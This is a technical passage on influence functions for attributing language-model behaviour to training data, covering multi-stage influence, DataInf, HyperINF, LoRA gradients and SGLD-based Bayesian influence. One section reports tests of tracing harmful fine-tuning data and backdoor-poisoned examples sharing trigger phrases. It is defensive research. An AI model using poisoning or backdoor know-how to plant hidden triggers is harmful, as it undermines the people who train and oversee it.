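Some high-scoring sequences looked irrelevant, and in many of them nearly all the influence came from a handful of tokens. Grosse and colleagues labeled sequences spurious when the influence was this concentrated, and usually left them out of the examples they displayed. They could not tell whether these sequences reflected an error in the algorithm or a real effect.

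Conclusions about the size of scores depend more on the approximation's untested accuracy. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread roughly evenly across layers. Layerwise damping may contribute to this, since it prevents layers with large gradients from dominating the score.

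Even with an accurate IHVP, individual scores can be a poor way to choose groups of examples. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to select fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. Picking the examples with the best individual scores did worse than picking at random, because the top examples tended to repeat each other. Adding a term that penalizes overlap gave better results than earlier influence- and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks.

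### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant but computed influence on pretrained models. Their scores therefore describe how pretraining made a response possible, not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it. One could apply the usual formula to the fine-tuned model instead, unless fine-tuning replaced the output layer, because the model would then have no pretraining loss to differentiate.

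*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* connects the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the weights near their pretrained values. Let $\theta_{\text{pt}}$ be the pretrained weights and $J_{\text{ft}}$ the average fine-tuning loss. The fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are then taken to minimize

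$$J_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2.$$

At the minimum, $\nabla J_{\text{ft}}(\theta_{\text{ft}})+\alpha(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pt}})=0$. Giving a pretraining example extra weight $\epsilon$ moves $\theta_{\text{pt}}$ at the usual rate, $-H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}g_m$. Differentiating the condition shows how the fine-tuned weights follow:

$$(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)\frac{d\theta_{\text{ft}}}{d\epsilon}=\alpha\,\frac{d\theta_{\text{pt}}}{d\epsilon}.$$

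The multi-stage influence score is therefore

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\alpha\,g_q^\top(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}g_m,$$

with the query gradient computed on the fine-tuned model and the training gradient on the pretrained one. The paper leaves out the minus sign and the factor $\alpha$. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, but the sign reverses which examples count as helpful.

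Fine-tuning preserves a fraction $\alpha/(\mu+\alpha)$ of the change from pretraining along each eigenvector of $H_{\text{ft}}$, where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, it preserves the whole change where the fine-tuning loss is flat, but only about 0.1% where the curvature is 0.1. Fine-tuning data therefore overrides pretraining data in the directions that matter for the new task.

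The paper replaces both Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices and fits EK-FAC once for each model. It applies one inverse to the query gradient and the other to the gradient of every candidate training example. Since both matrices are symmetric, applying both inverses to the query gradient would give the same score with only two IHVPs per query.

To check the assumption, the paper compares the weights of BLOOM-560m and Pythia-2.8b with those of their fine-tuned versions, BLOOMZ-560m and dolly-v2-3b. In both cases, the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the penalty would have added 0.018 to BLOOMZ's training loss of 1.61 and 0.005 to dolly's loss of 0.82.

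The real training runs did not include this penalty, so closeness alone doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights would respond to a change in pretraining as the formula predicts. However, the penalty is a plausible substitute for stopping gradient descent early, because both preserve changes to the starting point in flat directions and erase them in steep ones.

The researchers then tested whether the scores could find sentences that state a given fact. They asked BLOOMZ-560m factual questions and ranked a collection of sentences for each one. With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, multi-stage scores found the right sentences more often than ordinary influence scores, gradient dot products or a word-overlap search did. With damping of $10^{-4}$, their advantage over ordinary influence scores and gradient dot products was small, because heavy damping makes both kinds of influence score behave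 like dot products.

Even the best method's retrieval was far from perfect. The benchmark also assumes that the model learned each fact from a sentence that states it. BLOOM's pretraining data contained about 97% of the answers, but the model may have learned them from other texts.

In a case study, the researchers asked dolly-v2-3b where fortune cookies came from, and it answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest multi-stage score was about fortune cookies, but it says they are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The search had already narrowed the candidates to texts similar to the query, so a result on the right topic is weak evidence for the influence score.

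## Closed-form influence for LoRA adapters

Many fine-tuned models differ from their pretrained versions only by small added matrices, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. An adapter has far fewer parameters than the weights it modifies, so its curvature matrix is much smaller. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formula for inverting this matrix that needs no iterative solver or eigenvectors. The formula is fast because it replaces the inverse of an average with an average of many simple inverses. This replacement often brings the scores close to a plain dot product of gradients.

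### Small blocks of parameters

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices alongside it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, $A$ is $r\times M$ and $B$ is $P\times r$. (This $A$ is unrelated to K-FAC's factor of the same name.) The rank $r$ is small, often between 1 and 64, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ each have 32,768 entries, while $W_0$ has 16.8 million. Storing the curvature matrix for $A$ or $B$ alone takes 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with 1.1 petabytes for $W_0$.

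The Hessian for all of a model's adapters is still too large to invert directly. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) computes influence through all the LoRA weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. There are about 1.2 million of these weights, so storing their full Hessian would take almost 6 terabytes. The paper therefore solves the damped linear system iteratively. DataInf avoids iteration by ignoring the Hessian terms that link different layers, as K-FAC does.

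Scores computed through an adapter cover only the fine-tuning data, not what the model learned in pretraining. They also depend on which matrices $B$ and $A$ represent the adapter's update, and this choice is arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that many pairs of matrices have the same product $BA$ but different gradients. For example, doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the model unchanged but doubles the gradients for $A$ and halves those for $B$. In a gradient dot product, $A$'s contribution becomes four times larger and $B$'s four times smaller. Layerwise damping, as Grosse and colleagues use with EK-FAC, cancels the effect of this rescaling, but not when only some of the $r$ components are rescaled.

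### Deriving DataInf

Take one block of $D$ parameters, and let $g_i$ be the part of training gradient $i$ that belongs to it. DataInf starts from the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the training labels. The damped inverse it aims to approximate is

$$\left(\frac1N\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}=\left(\frac1N\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)\right)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the inverse of an average of $N$ matrices. DataInf exchanges the two operations and averages the inverses instead:

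$$\left(\frac1N\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)\right)^{-1}\approx\frac1N\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

This is the only new approximation. Each matrix on the right is easy to invert, because its eigenvalue is $\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2$ along $g_i$ and $\lambda$ in every perpendicular direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives

$$\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\left(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right).$$

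Averaging these inverses, multiplying by the two gradients and adding up the blocks $\ell$ gives the DataInf score:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_\ell\frac{1}{\lambda_\ell}\left(g_{q,\ell}^\top g_{m,\ell}-\frac1N\sum_i\frac{(g_{q,\ell}^\top g_{i,\ell})(g_{i,\ell}^\top g_{m,\ell})}{\lambda_\ell+\lVert g_{i,\ell}\rVert^2}\right).$$

Within each block, the score is a plain dot product minus a correction, divided by the damping. Computing the correction separately for every example would take $N^2$ dot products. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by first computing the IHVP for each block,

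$$v=\frac1\lambda\left(g_q-\frac1N\sum_i\frac{g_i^\top g_q}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\,g_i\right),$$

and then taking its dot product with each training gradient. For $L$ blocks, this takes on the order of $NDL$ operations and enough working memory for $D$ numbers. Building and inverting the exact matrices takes $ND^2L+D^3L$ operations and memory for $D^2$ numbers. The memory figure for DataInf leaves out the training gradients, which the program must either save or recompute because it uses them more than once.

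### What the exchange does to the inverse

Suppose a block has 1,000 training gradients of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, and the damping is 0.001. The average curvature along any one of them is also 0.001, because only one example in 1,000 contributes to it. The true damped inverse along that gradient is therefore $1/0.002=500$. DataInf gives

$$\frac{1}{0.001}\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\cdot\frac{1}{1.001}\right)\approx999.$$

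Both methods give a weight of 1,000 to a direction with no curvature. In the directions of the gradients, the true inverse halves this weight, but DataInf reduces it by only 0.1%. If all 1,000 gradients were identical, swapping the order of averaging and inversion would be exact, because averaging identical matrices changes nothing.

The general pattern follows from comparing each direction's weight with $1/\lambda$, the weight of a flat direction. The exact inverse reduces the weight of an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ by a fraction $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$. These fractions add up to the effective dimension, which can be in the hundreds or thousands. DataInf's reductions add up to

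$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

which is always less than 1. DataInf can therefore halve the weight of at most one direction in each block, or take a tenth off the weight of at most nine.

Kwon and colleagues use Grosse and colleagues' damping rule, a tenth of the block's mean eigenvalue. For a block of 4,096 parameters whose gradients all have the same length, this rule gives:

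| Share of squared gradient length along a direction | Reduction in the exact inverse | Reduction in DataInf |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 50% |
| 10% | 99.98% | 10% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 1% |
| 1/4,096 (the average) | 91% | 0.02% |

Within a block, DataInf therefore ranks examples much as a dot product does, unless a few directions account for much of most gradients. It partly removes those directions, which can change the ranking, but it still gives the direction in the top row about 10,000 times its weight in the exact inverse.

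The layerwise damping also gives blocks with small gradients more weight than they have in a plain dot product. Dividing each block's dot product by that block's damping would give the same benefit without using any inverse.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the gradient entries and the damping are bounded, the largest error in the inverse grows at most in proportion to $D^2$, and they argue that DataInf is therefore particularly suited to LoRA's small blocks. But the proof's bound also contains a factor of $1/\lambda^3$, and a simpler bound is always tighter. The eigenvalues of both inverses are between 0 and $1/\lambda$, so the error can't exceed $1/\lambda$, whatever the block size. The theorem is therefore not a good reason to expect better results from small blocks. The proof does show that the error is one-sided, since DataInf never gives a direction less weight than the exact inverse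 does.

For small datasets there is also an exact closed form. If the rows of a matrix $Y$ are the training gradients,

$$\left(\frac1N Y^\top Y+\lambda I\right)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Big(I-Y^\top\big(YY^\top+N\lambda I\big)^{-1}Y\Big).$$

The matrix left to invert is only $N\times N$. DataInf in effect replaces it with a diagonal matrix, which discards the overlaps between training examples. Kwon and colleagues' language-model tests used 900 training examples, so the exact version would require inverting only a 900 by 900 matrix for each block.

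### DataInf's measured accuracy and speed

Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with the exact damped inverse on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4 on four text classification tasks, after flipping 20% of the training labels. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC with rank 1, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf was the most accurate of the three at every rank, although its correlation generally fell as the rank increased.

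LiSSA was a weak baseline here because it ran for only 10 iterations. Under the damping rule above, the largest eigenvalue is at least ten times $\lambda$ and usually far more, so by Klochkov and Liu's formula LiSSA would need at least 22 iterations and probably thousands.

Another test used the same models to measure how well each method finds the flipped labels. DataInf outperformed the dot product and LiSSA on all four datasets and did about as well as the exact inverse. On some datasets it outperformed the exact inverse, which suggests that the task is a poor measure of how accurate an approximate inverse is.

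Scoring 4,500 examples from the question-pair dataset QQP took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 with LiSSA and 11,279 with the exact inverse. The last figure probably reflects the implementation, because at rank 4 the exact calculation takes on the order of $10^{13}$ operations, which a modern GPU can do in seconds.

The largest tests used Llama-2-13B-chat and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each dataset consisted of several classes, such as ten kinds of arithmetic problem, and a method succeeded if it ranked training examples from the query's class as the most helpful. AUC is the chance that an example from the query's class ranks above one from another class. Recall is the share of the top n examples that belong to the query's class, where n is the number of training examples in that class.

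| Task | AUC, dot product | AUC, DataInf | Recall, dot product | Recall, DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Math problems, answer only | 0.770 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Math problems with reasoning | 0.772 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.996 |
| Image style | 0.692 | 0.820 | 0.533 | 0.687 |
| Image subject | 0.820 | 0.865 | 0.210 | 0.315 |

DataInf's advantage on the math problems is surprisingly large for a method so close to a dot product. It could come from removing a direction that all the math problems share, or from weighting the blocks differently. Kwon and colleagues did not compare DataInf with a dot product weighted in the same way, so the results don't show which. The problems in each class share a template and differ mainly in their numbers, so a method can find the right class mostly by recognizing the wording. The fine-tuned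 model answered only 20% of the problems correctly without reasoning and 31% with it.

### HyperINF and Schulz's iteration

Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *HyperINF*, keep the inverse of the average and compute it iteratively. Let $K$ be a damped curvature matrix and $X_0$ a first guess at its inverse. Schulz's method repeats the step

$$X_{t+1}=X_t(2I-KX_t).$$

If $E_t=I-KX_t$ is the remaining error, then $KX_{t+1}=(I-E_t)(I+E_t)=I-E_t^2$, so $E_{t+1}=E_t^2$. Each step squares the error. The method is therefore certain to converge if

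$$\lVert I-KX_0\rVert<1.$$

When $X_0$ is a constant $c$ times the identity, $c$ must be positive and less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $K$.

From the same starting point, $t$ Schulz steps sum the first $2^t$ terms of the series that LiSSA adds one at a time. In the two-parameter example with damping 0.1, eight Schulz steps are enough where LiSSA needs 230. But each Schulz step multiplies full matrices, so the method is practical only when the matrix is small.

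Even one LoRA matrix can be too large. With a layer width of 4,096 and a rank of 16, its curvature matrix takes 17 gigabytes. Zhou and colleagues arrange each training gradient as a matrix $\Gamma_i$ with one column for each of the $r$ rank components. They assume that the columns are independent, have mean zero and follow the same distribution. The curvature matrix then consists of $r$ identical blocks, and after dropping a constant factor they compute the IHVP as

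$$\left(\frac1N\sum_i\Gamma_i\Gamma_i^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}V,$$

where $V$ is the query gradient in the same arrangement. The matrix to invert is now 4,096 by 4,096 and takes 67 megabytes. This amounts to keeping one Kronecker factor and replacing the other with the identity.

The independence assumption is doubtful for LoRA. When a layer acts once per example, every column of the gradient for $B$ is a multiple of the same vector, the gradient at the layer's output. The columns can still be uncorrelated on average, but that depends on the adapter's arbitrary coordinates. In a test at rank 8, the simplified matrix worked about as well as the full empirical Fisher matrix for finding mislabeled examples.

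Zhou and colleagues first tested the solvers on random matrices with up to 4,096 rows. Schulz's method reached a low error within 20 steps in every case, while LiSSA often diverged. Their version of LiSSA had no step size, so it could converge only if every eigenvalue was below 2. For random gradients with standard normal entries, the largest eigenvalue is about $(1+\sqrt{D/N})^2$, where $D$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of examples. With 6,400 examples, that is 1.6 for 512 parameters, where LiSSA converged, and 3.2 for 4,096 parameters, where it did not. A suitable step size would have prevented the divergence.

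HyperINF doesn't need Schulz's method either. On matrices with 4,096 rows, PyTorch's standard inverse took 0.07 seconds and had an error of $2.1\times10^{-8}$, compared with $2.7\times10^{-8}$ for Schulz's method. The paper reports a time of 0.001 seconds for Schulz's method, but 20 steps at this size take about 5.5 trillion operations, over ten times what the A100 GPU can do in that time. HyperINF's advantage over DataInf more likely comes from inverting the average curvature, regardless of the inversion method.

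That advantage was clear in detecting mislabeled data. Zhou and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for RoBERTa-large on six text classification tasks with 20% of the labels flipped, and measured the share of flipped labels among the highest-scoring examples:

| Method | Found in the top 20% | Found in the top 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| LiSSA, 10 iterations | 36.4% | 46.0% |
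| Gradient dot product | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| DataInf | 51.7% | 61.1% |
| HyperINF | 57.7% | 71.9% |

DataInf was only two to three points ahead of the dot product, as expected from its formula, but it beat HyperINF on one task, the sentiment dataset SST-2.

In another experiment, they selected fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B. With LoRA fine-tuning on 20% of the data, average accuracy on four reasoning tasks was 48.1% for HyperINF, 47.1% for DataInf, 46.9% for both LiSSA and the dot product, and 46.1% for random selection. When they fine-tuned all the weights on 40% of the data, HyperINF led by much more, with 60.3% compared with 54.8% for the dot product and 53.1% for DataInf. EK-FAC reached only 49.1%, below the dot product, so accuracy after data selection isn't a reliable measure of how well a method approximates the inverse Hessian.

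Zhou and colleagues also tested the scores by retraining. For each method, they sorted the training examples into five groups by score, then retrained without each group in turn. Over the six classification tasks, the rank correlation between scores and measured effects averaged 0.57 for HyperINF and 0.02 for DataInf. This is the most direct evidence for HyperINF, but with only five groups, a correlation of at least 0.7 occurs by chance about 12% of the time.

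### Do the scores work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B chat models with rank-4 adapters and tested DataInf, LiSSA with 10 iterations, the dot product and RepSim, which ignores gradients and compares the model's internal representation of the last token in each text.

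They used three kinds of task. One was to trace a harmful response to harmful examples mixed into ordinary fine-tuning data. Another was to match a query to training examples of the same class. The last was to find poisoned examples containing the same trigger phrase as the query. The table gives the share of Llama-2-7B queries for which the top-ranked example was of the expected kind:

| Test | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
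|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 8% of examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Math problems, 10 classes | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, 5 triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, DataInf did no better than chance. RepSim was far better at putting a relevant example first, but on Mistral-7B with 8% harmful data, its top 20 examples included only 16% of the harmful ones.

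Li and colleagues reused the sentence transformations and math problems from Kwon and colleagues, but their results were almost reversed. On the math problems with reasoning, recall rose from 0.258 to 0.851 for the dot product and fell from 0.996 to 0.852 for DataInf. On the sentence transformations, recall fell from 0.985 to 0.126 for the dot product and from 0.997 to 0.244 for DataInf. The two studies used different model sizes, adapter ranks and numbers of training epochs. Retrieval results from one fine-tuning setup are therefore a poor guide to how a method will do in another.

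These tests also assume that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the query. That is plausible for a backdoor, which the model can learn only from poisoned examples, but less certain for a general skill. Li and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better models for emotions and sentence transformations, and all the methods did about equally well on math.

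### Which of the proposed causes concern the inverse

Li and colleagues propose three causes for the failures. One is errors in the approximate inverse. The other two, uncertain convergence of fine-tuning and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behavior, do not involve the inverse.

They argue that a low-rank Hessian makes the damped inverse close to $I/\lambda$, so that scores reduce to dot products. Their proof uses a series that converges only if the largest eigenvalue is smaller than $\lambda$, which low rank doesn't guarantee. The series can't converge under their damping rule, also used by Kwon and colleagues, because it sets $\lambda$ below the average eigenvalue and therefore below the largest. The damped inverse does have weight $1/\lambda$ in the many flat directions of a low-rank matrix, but with the empirical Fisher matrix these directions don't affect the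 score, because every training gradient lies entirely within the directions that have curvature.

A simpler explanation for the similar results of the dot product and LiSSA is that ten iterations with a small step size leave LiSSA's answer almost proportional to the query gradient. Kwon and colleagues found that LiSSA often gave invalid values on their larger models, and that it matched the dot product after they rescaled the gradients. DataInf stays close to a dot product by construction. Li and colleagues tested neither EK-FAC nor an exact inverse, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a better inverse would have helped.

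The evidence of uncertain convergence is that DataInf and the dot product rose and fell in accuracy together during fine-tuning. A more accurate inverse Hessian would not fix this problem, which comes from the gradients or the influence formula itself.

As evidence of the mismatch with behavior, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the parameters. Harmless and harmful data both moved them by 0.13, but the harmless data changed the success rate of harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful data changed it by 90.7. This distance doesn't include the direction of the change. An influence score does, because it is the dot product of the parameter change with the query gradient, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores. The measurement therefore doesn't show that influence scores miss changes in behavior, although a linear prediction may still fail when the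 behavior changes this much.

### Kronecker factors for adapters

Kwon and colleagues doubted that EK-FAC could work with LoRA, because it needs gradients that are outer products, and Zhou and colleagues left it out of their LoRA experiments for a similar reason. But each LoRA matrix is itself a linear layer. If $a$ is the input to the original layer and $\delta$ the gradient at its output, the gradients are

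$$\nabla_BL=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\delta\,(Aa)^\top,\qquad \nabla_AL=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,(B^\top\delta)\,a^\top.$$

The gradients with respect to $A$ and $B$ are each an outer product for a single token and a sum of outer products for many tokens, as in any transformer layer. K-FAC therefore applies to each matrix separately, and one of its two factors is only $r\times r$. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) builds Kronecker-factored curvature for $A$ and $B$ this way.

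*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) collects K-FAC statistics and compressed training gradients during LoRA fine-tuning, which avoids separate passes over the data afterwards. This added 2.6% to the training time of the language model Pythia-1B, compared with 10.7% for the best such setup of LogIX, an existing attribution library. For Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. On a small transformer, the LDS of the two tools differed by only 0.002, so Traceprop's advantage was speed rather than accuracy. In tests with planted backdoors and mislabeled examples, gradient attribution did no better than ranking examples by gradient length or similarity of representations.

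## Estimating influence by sampling nearby parameters

The Bayesian influence function samples many random parameter settings near the trained ones and measures how the training and query losses vary together across them. It doesn't require an inverse or a factored curvature matrix. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea from Bayesian statistics to individual trained networks. For a quadratic loss, the covariance between two losses is proportional to the damped influence score. On real networks, the samples can also reflect features of the loss that the Hessian misses, but the estimates are noisy and depend on how far the samples spread.

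### From a covariance to the influence score

Suppose we draw parameters at random with probability density

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\tau J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2\Big).$$

The most likely settings have a low training loss and lie close to the trained parameters $\theta^\star$. The inverse temperature $\tau$ (often written $n\beta$) sets how much the loss matters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull toward $\theta^\star$.

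Giving example $z_m$ extra weight $\epsilon$ multiplies the density at each $\theta$ by $e^{-\tau\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)}$, up to a constant. Differentiating the average query value at $\epsilon=0$ then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\mathbb{E}[f]=-\tau\big(\mathbb{E}[fL_m]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[L_m]\big)=-\tau\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,L_m),$$

where $L_m$ is short for $L(z_m,\theta)$. The extra weight makes settings with a high loss on $z_m$ rarer. If the query value also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, use the same identity to estimate the uncertainty of Bayesian averages. Kreer and colleagues leave out the factor $\tau$, which doesn't affect the ranking of examples.

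Now suppose that $J$ is quadratic with its minimum at $\theta^\star$, and that $f$ and $L_m$ are linear. The samples then follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $(\tau H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, so

$$-\tau\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,L_m)=-\tau\,g_q^\top(\tau H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_m=-g_q^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{\tau}I\Big)^{-1}g_m.$$

This is the classical score with damping $\lambda=\gamma/\tau$. In the two-parameter example, setting $\tau=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$ gives samples with variance $1/10.1\approx0.099$ along the steep axis and $1/0.2=5$ along the flat one. With both gradients equal to $(1,1)$, the covariance is $0.099+5=5.099$, which equals the magnitude of the exact damped score. Flat directions contribute most to the covariance because the samples spread furthest along them.

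The matrix in this formula is the full Hessian, because the samples depend on the actual loss. Even with perfect sampling, the influence estimates would therefore differ from those of EK-FAC, which approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

### Langevin dynamics near the trained model

Software can't draw directly from this distribution for a neural network. Kreer and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, had already used it with a pull toward the trained parameters to measure the complexity of networks. Starting from $\theta^\star$, each step computes

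$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\big(\tau\nabla\tilde J_t(\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\theta^\star)\big)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla\tilde J_t$ is a minibatch gradient and $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. After each step, the program runs the model on every training example and query to be scored and saves the losses. It usually runs several independent chains of steps and may discard the first part of each. It then computes the covariances for all pairs at once.

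The pull limits how far the samples spread. Along a direction with no curvature, their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the region that the samples cover, but it also increases the damping unless $\tau$ is raised with it to keep the damping fixed.

Kreer and colleagues' settings imply heavy damping:

| Experiment | $\tau$ | $\gamma$ | Implied damping $\gamma/\tau$ |
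|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 images | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| ResNet-9 retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| Pythia timing | 30 | 300 | 10 |

EK-FAC used a damping of $10^{-8}$ on ResNet-9. The two methods therefore estimated quite different damped scores, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the inverse with samples.

The step size has the same trade-off as in LiSSA. Along a direction with curvature $\mu$, each step multiplies the average displacement from the center by $1-\eta(\tau\mu+\gamma)/2$. For the steepest direction to remain stable, $\eta$ must be below $4/(\tau\mu_{\max}+\gamma)$, while the flattest directions take about $2/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to reach their full spread. The number of steps therefore grows with the condition number $(\mu_{\max}+\lambda)/\lambda$. As in LiSSA, stopping too early acts like stronger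 damping.

These calculations assume a quadratic loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD hold only if the gradient doesn't grow too fast with distance, a condition that even deep linear networks violate. They tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, because the correct value of one measure of local geometry is known for these networks. The most accurate sampler was a version of SGLD that scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, as the RMSProp optimizer does. Kreer and colleagues also found that this version worked well over a wider range of settings.

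Finding good settings still takes trial and error. *Patterning* (2026) used 5,000 draws per chain on a bracket-matching task because larger steps tended to make sampling unstable. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) searched over step size, temperature and pull at several training checkpoints, and left the best way to tune them to future work.

### Noise and computing time

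With $n$ independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. With 2,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.022. If a million unrelated training examples were scored against one query, the highest correlation would be about 0.11 by chance, so a real correlation of 0.05 would be hard to find.

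For a quadratic loss, this noise is the same as in random projection. Each example is represented by a list of $n$ losses, and the covariance between two examples is a dot product of their lists after subtracting each list's mean. In effect, sampling multiplies the gradients by the square root of the damped inverse and then projects them to $n$ random dimensions.

Successive samples are correlated because each starts where the last one ended. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) therefore recommends judging a run by its effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the same precision. With the ResNet-9 settings, plain SGLD moves 5% of the way back to the center per step along flat directions. The 400 draws would then have an effective sample size of about 20 for estimating covariances in those directions. RMSProp scaling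 would change this figure.

The main computation is running the model on every scored example at every draw. EK-FAC needs one gradient per training example, which takes about as long to compute as three forward passes and can be reused for many queries. Sampling with 2,000 draws needs 2,000 forward passes per training example, nearly 700 times as much computation. Scoring the 10 million sequences that Grosse and colleagues scanned would take 20 billion forward passes.

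Sampling is more attractive for a small set of examples because it has no factors to fit. Kreer and colleagues timed both methods on the Pythia family of language models by scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries on four A100 GPUs. For the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used about as much GPU memory. EK-FAC's saved factors for the 2.8-billion-parameter model also took 41 gibibytes of disk space, while the sampling run saved only its results.

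Much of that speed advantage may come from how EK-FAC was fitted in the comparison. The fit used a million texts, whereas *Concept Influence* uses 5,000 examples by default, and it used memory-saving options that move some of the work to the CPU. Fitting on fewer texts would narrow the gap. EK-FAC can also reuse its factors for later queries, while the sampling method needs new forward passes for each query at every sampled parameter setting, so those settings must be stored or sampled again.

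Sampling has a clearer advantage for individual tokens. A language model's forward pass already computes a loss for each token, so the same samples give the influence of every training token on every query token. EK-FAC software usually gives the effect of each training token on the query as a whole. On Pythia-2.8B, the strongest token correlations linked words with similar meanings, such as "3" and "three" or "She" and the French "elle". Sampling also works with any differentiable layer, including normalization layers that EK-FAC leaves out.

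### Comparisons with retraining

Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with 2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, retrained it on 100 random subsets, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. Sampling and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, with sampling slightly better when the set of scored examples was small and EK-FAC slightly better when it was large. Both beat the gradient dot product and single-model TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling, because fitting its factors takes little time for such a small network.

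The results varied substantially between seeds, and the methods' scores rose and fell together. The scored network had trained for eight epochs, while the retrained ones had trained for only one. The paper's formula for the LDS correlates predictions and outcomes across queries within each subset, whereas the usual formula correlates them across subsets for each query. A method could score well on the paper's version partly by predicting which test images are difficult, which doesn't require predicting how the training data affects them.

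Sampling did worse than EK-FAC and the gradient dot product on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 100 random halves of the data. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the gradient dot product and 0.110 for sampling. The sampling score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings. The researchers attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect it to close. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the LDS for sampling was stable across settings as long as the sampled losses settled down.

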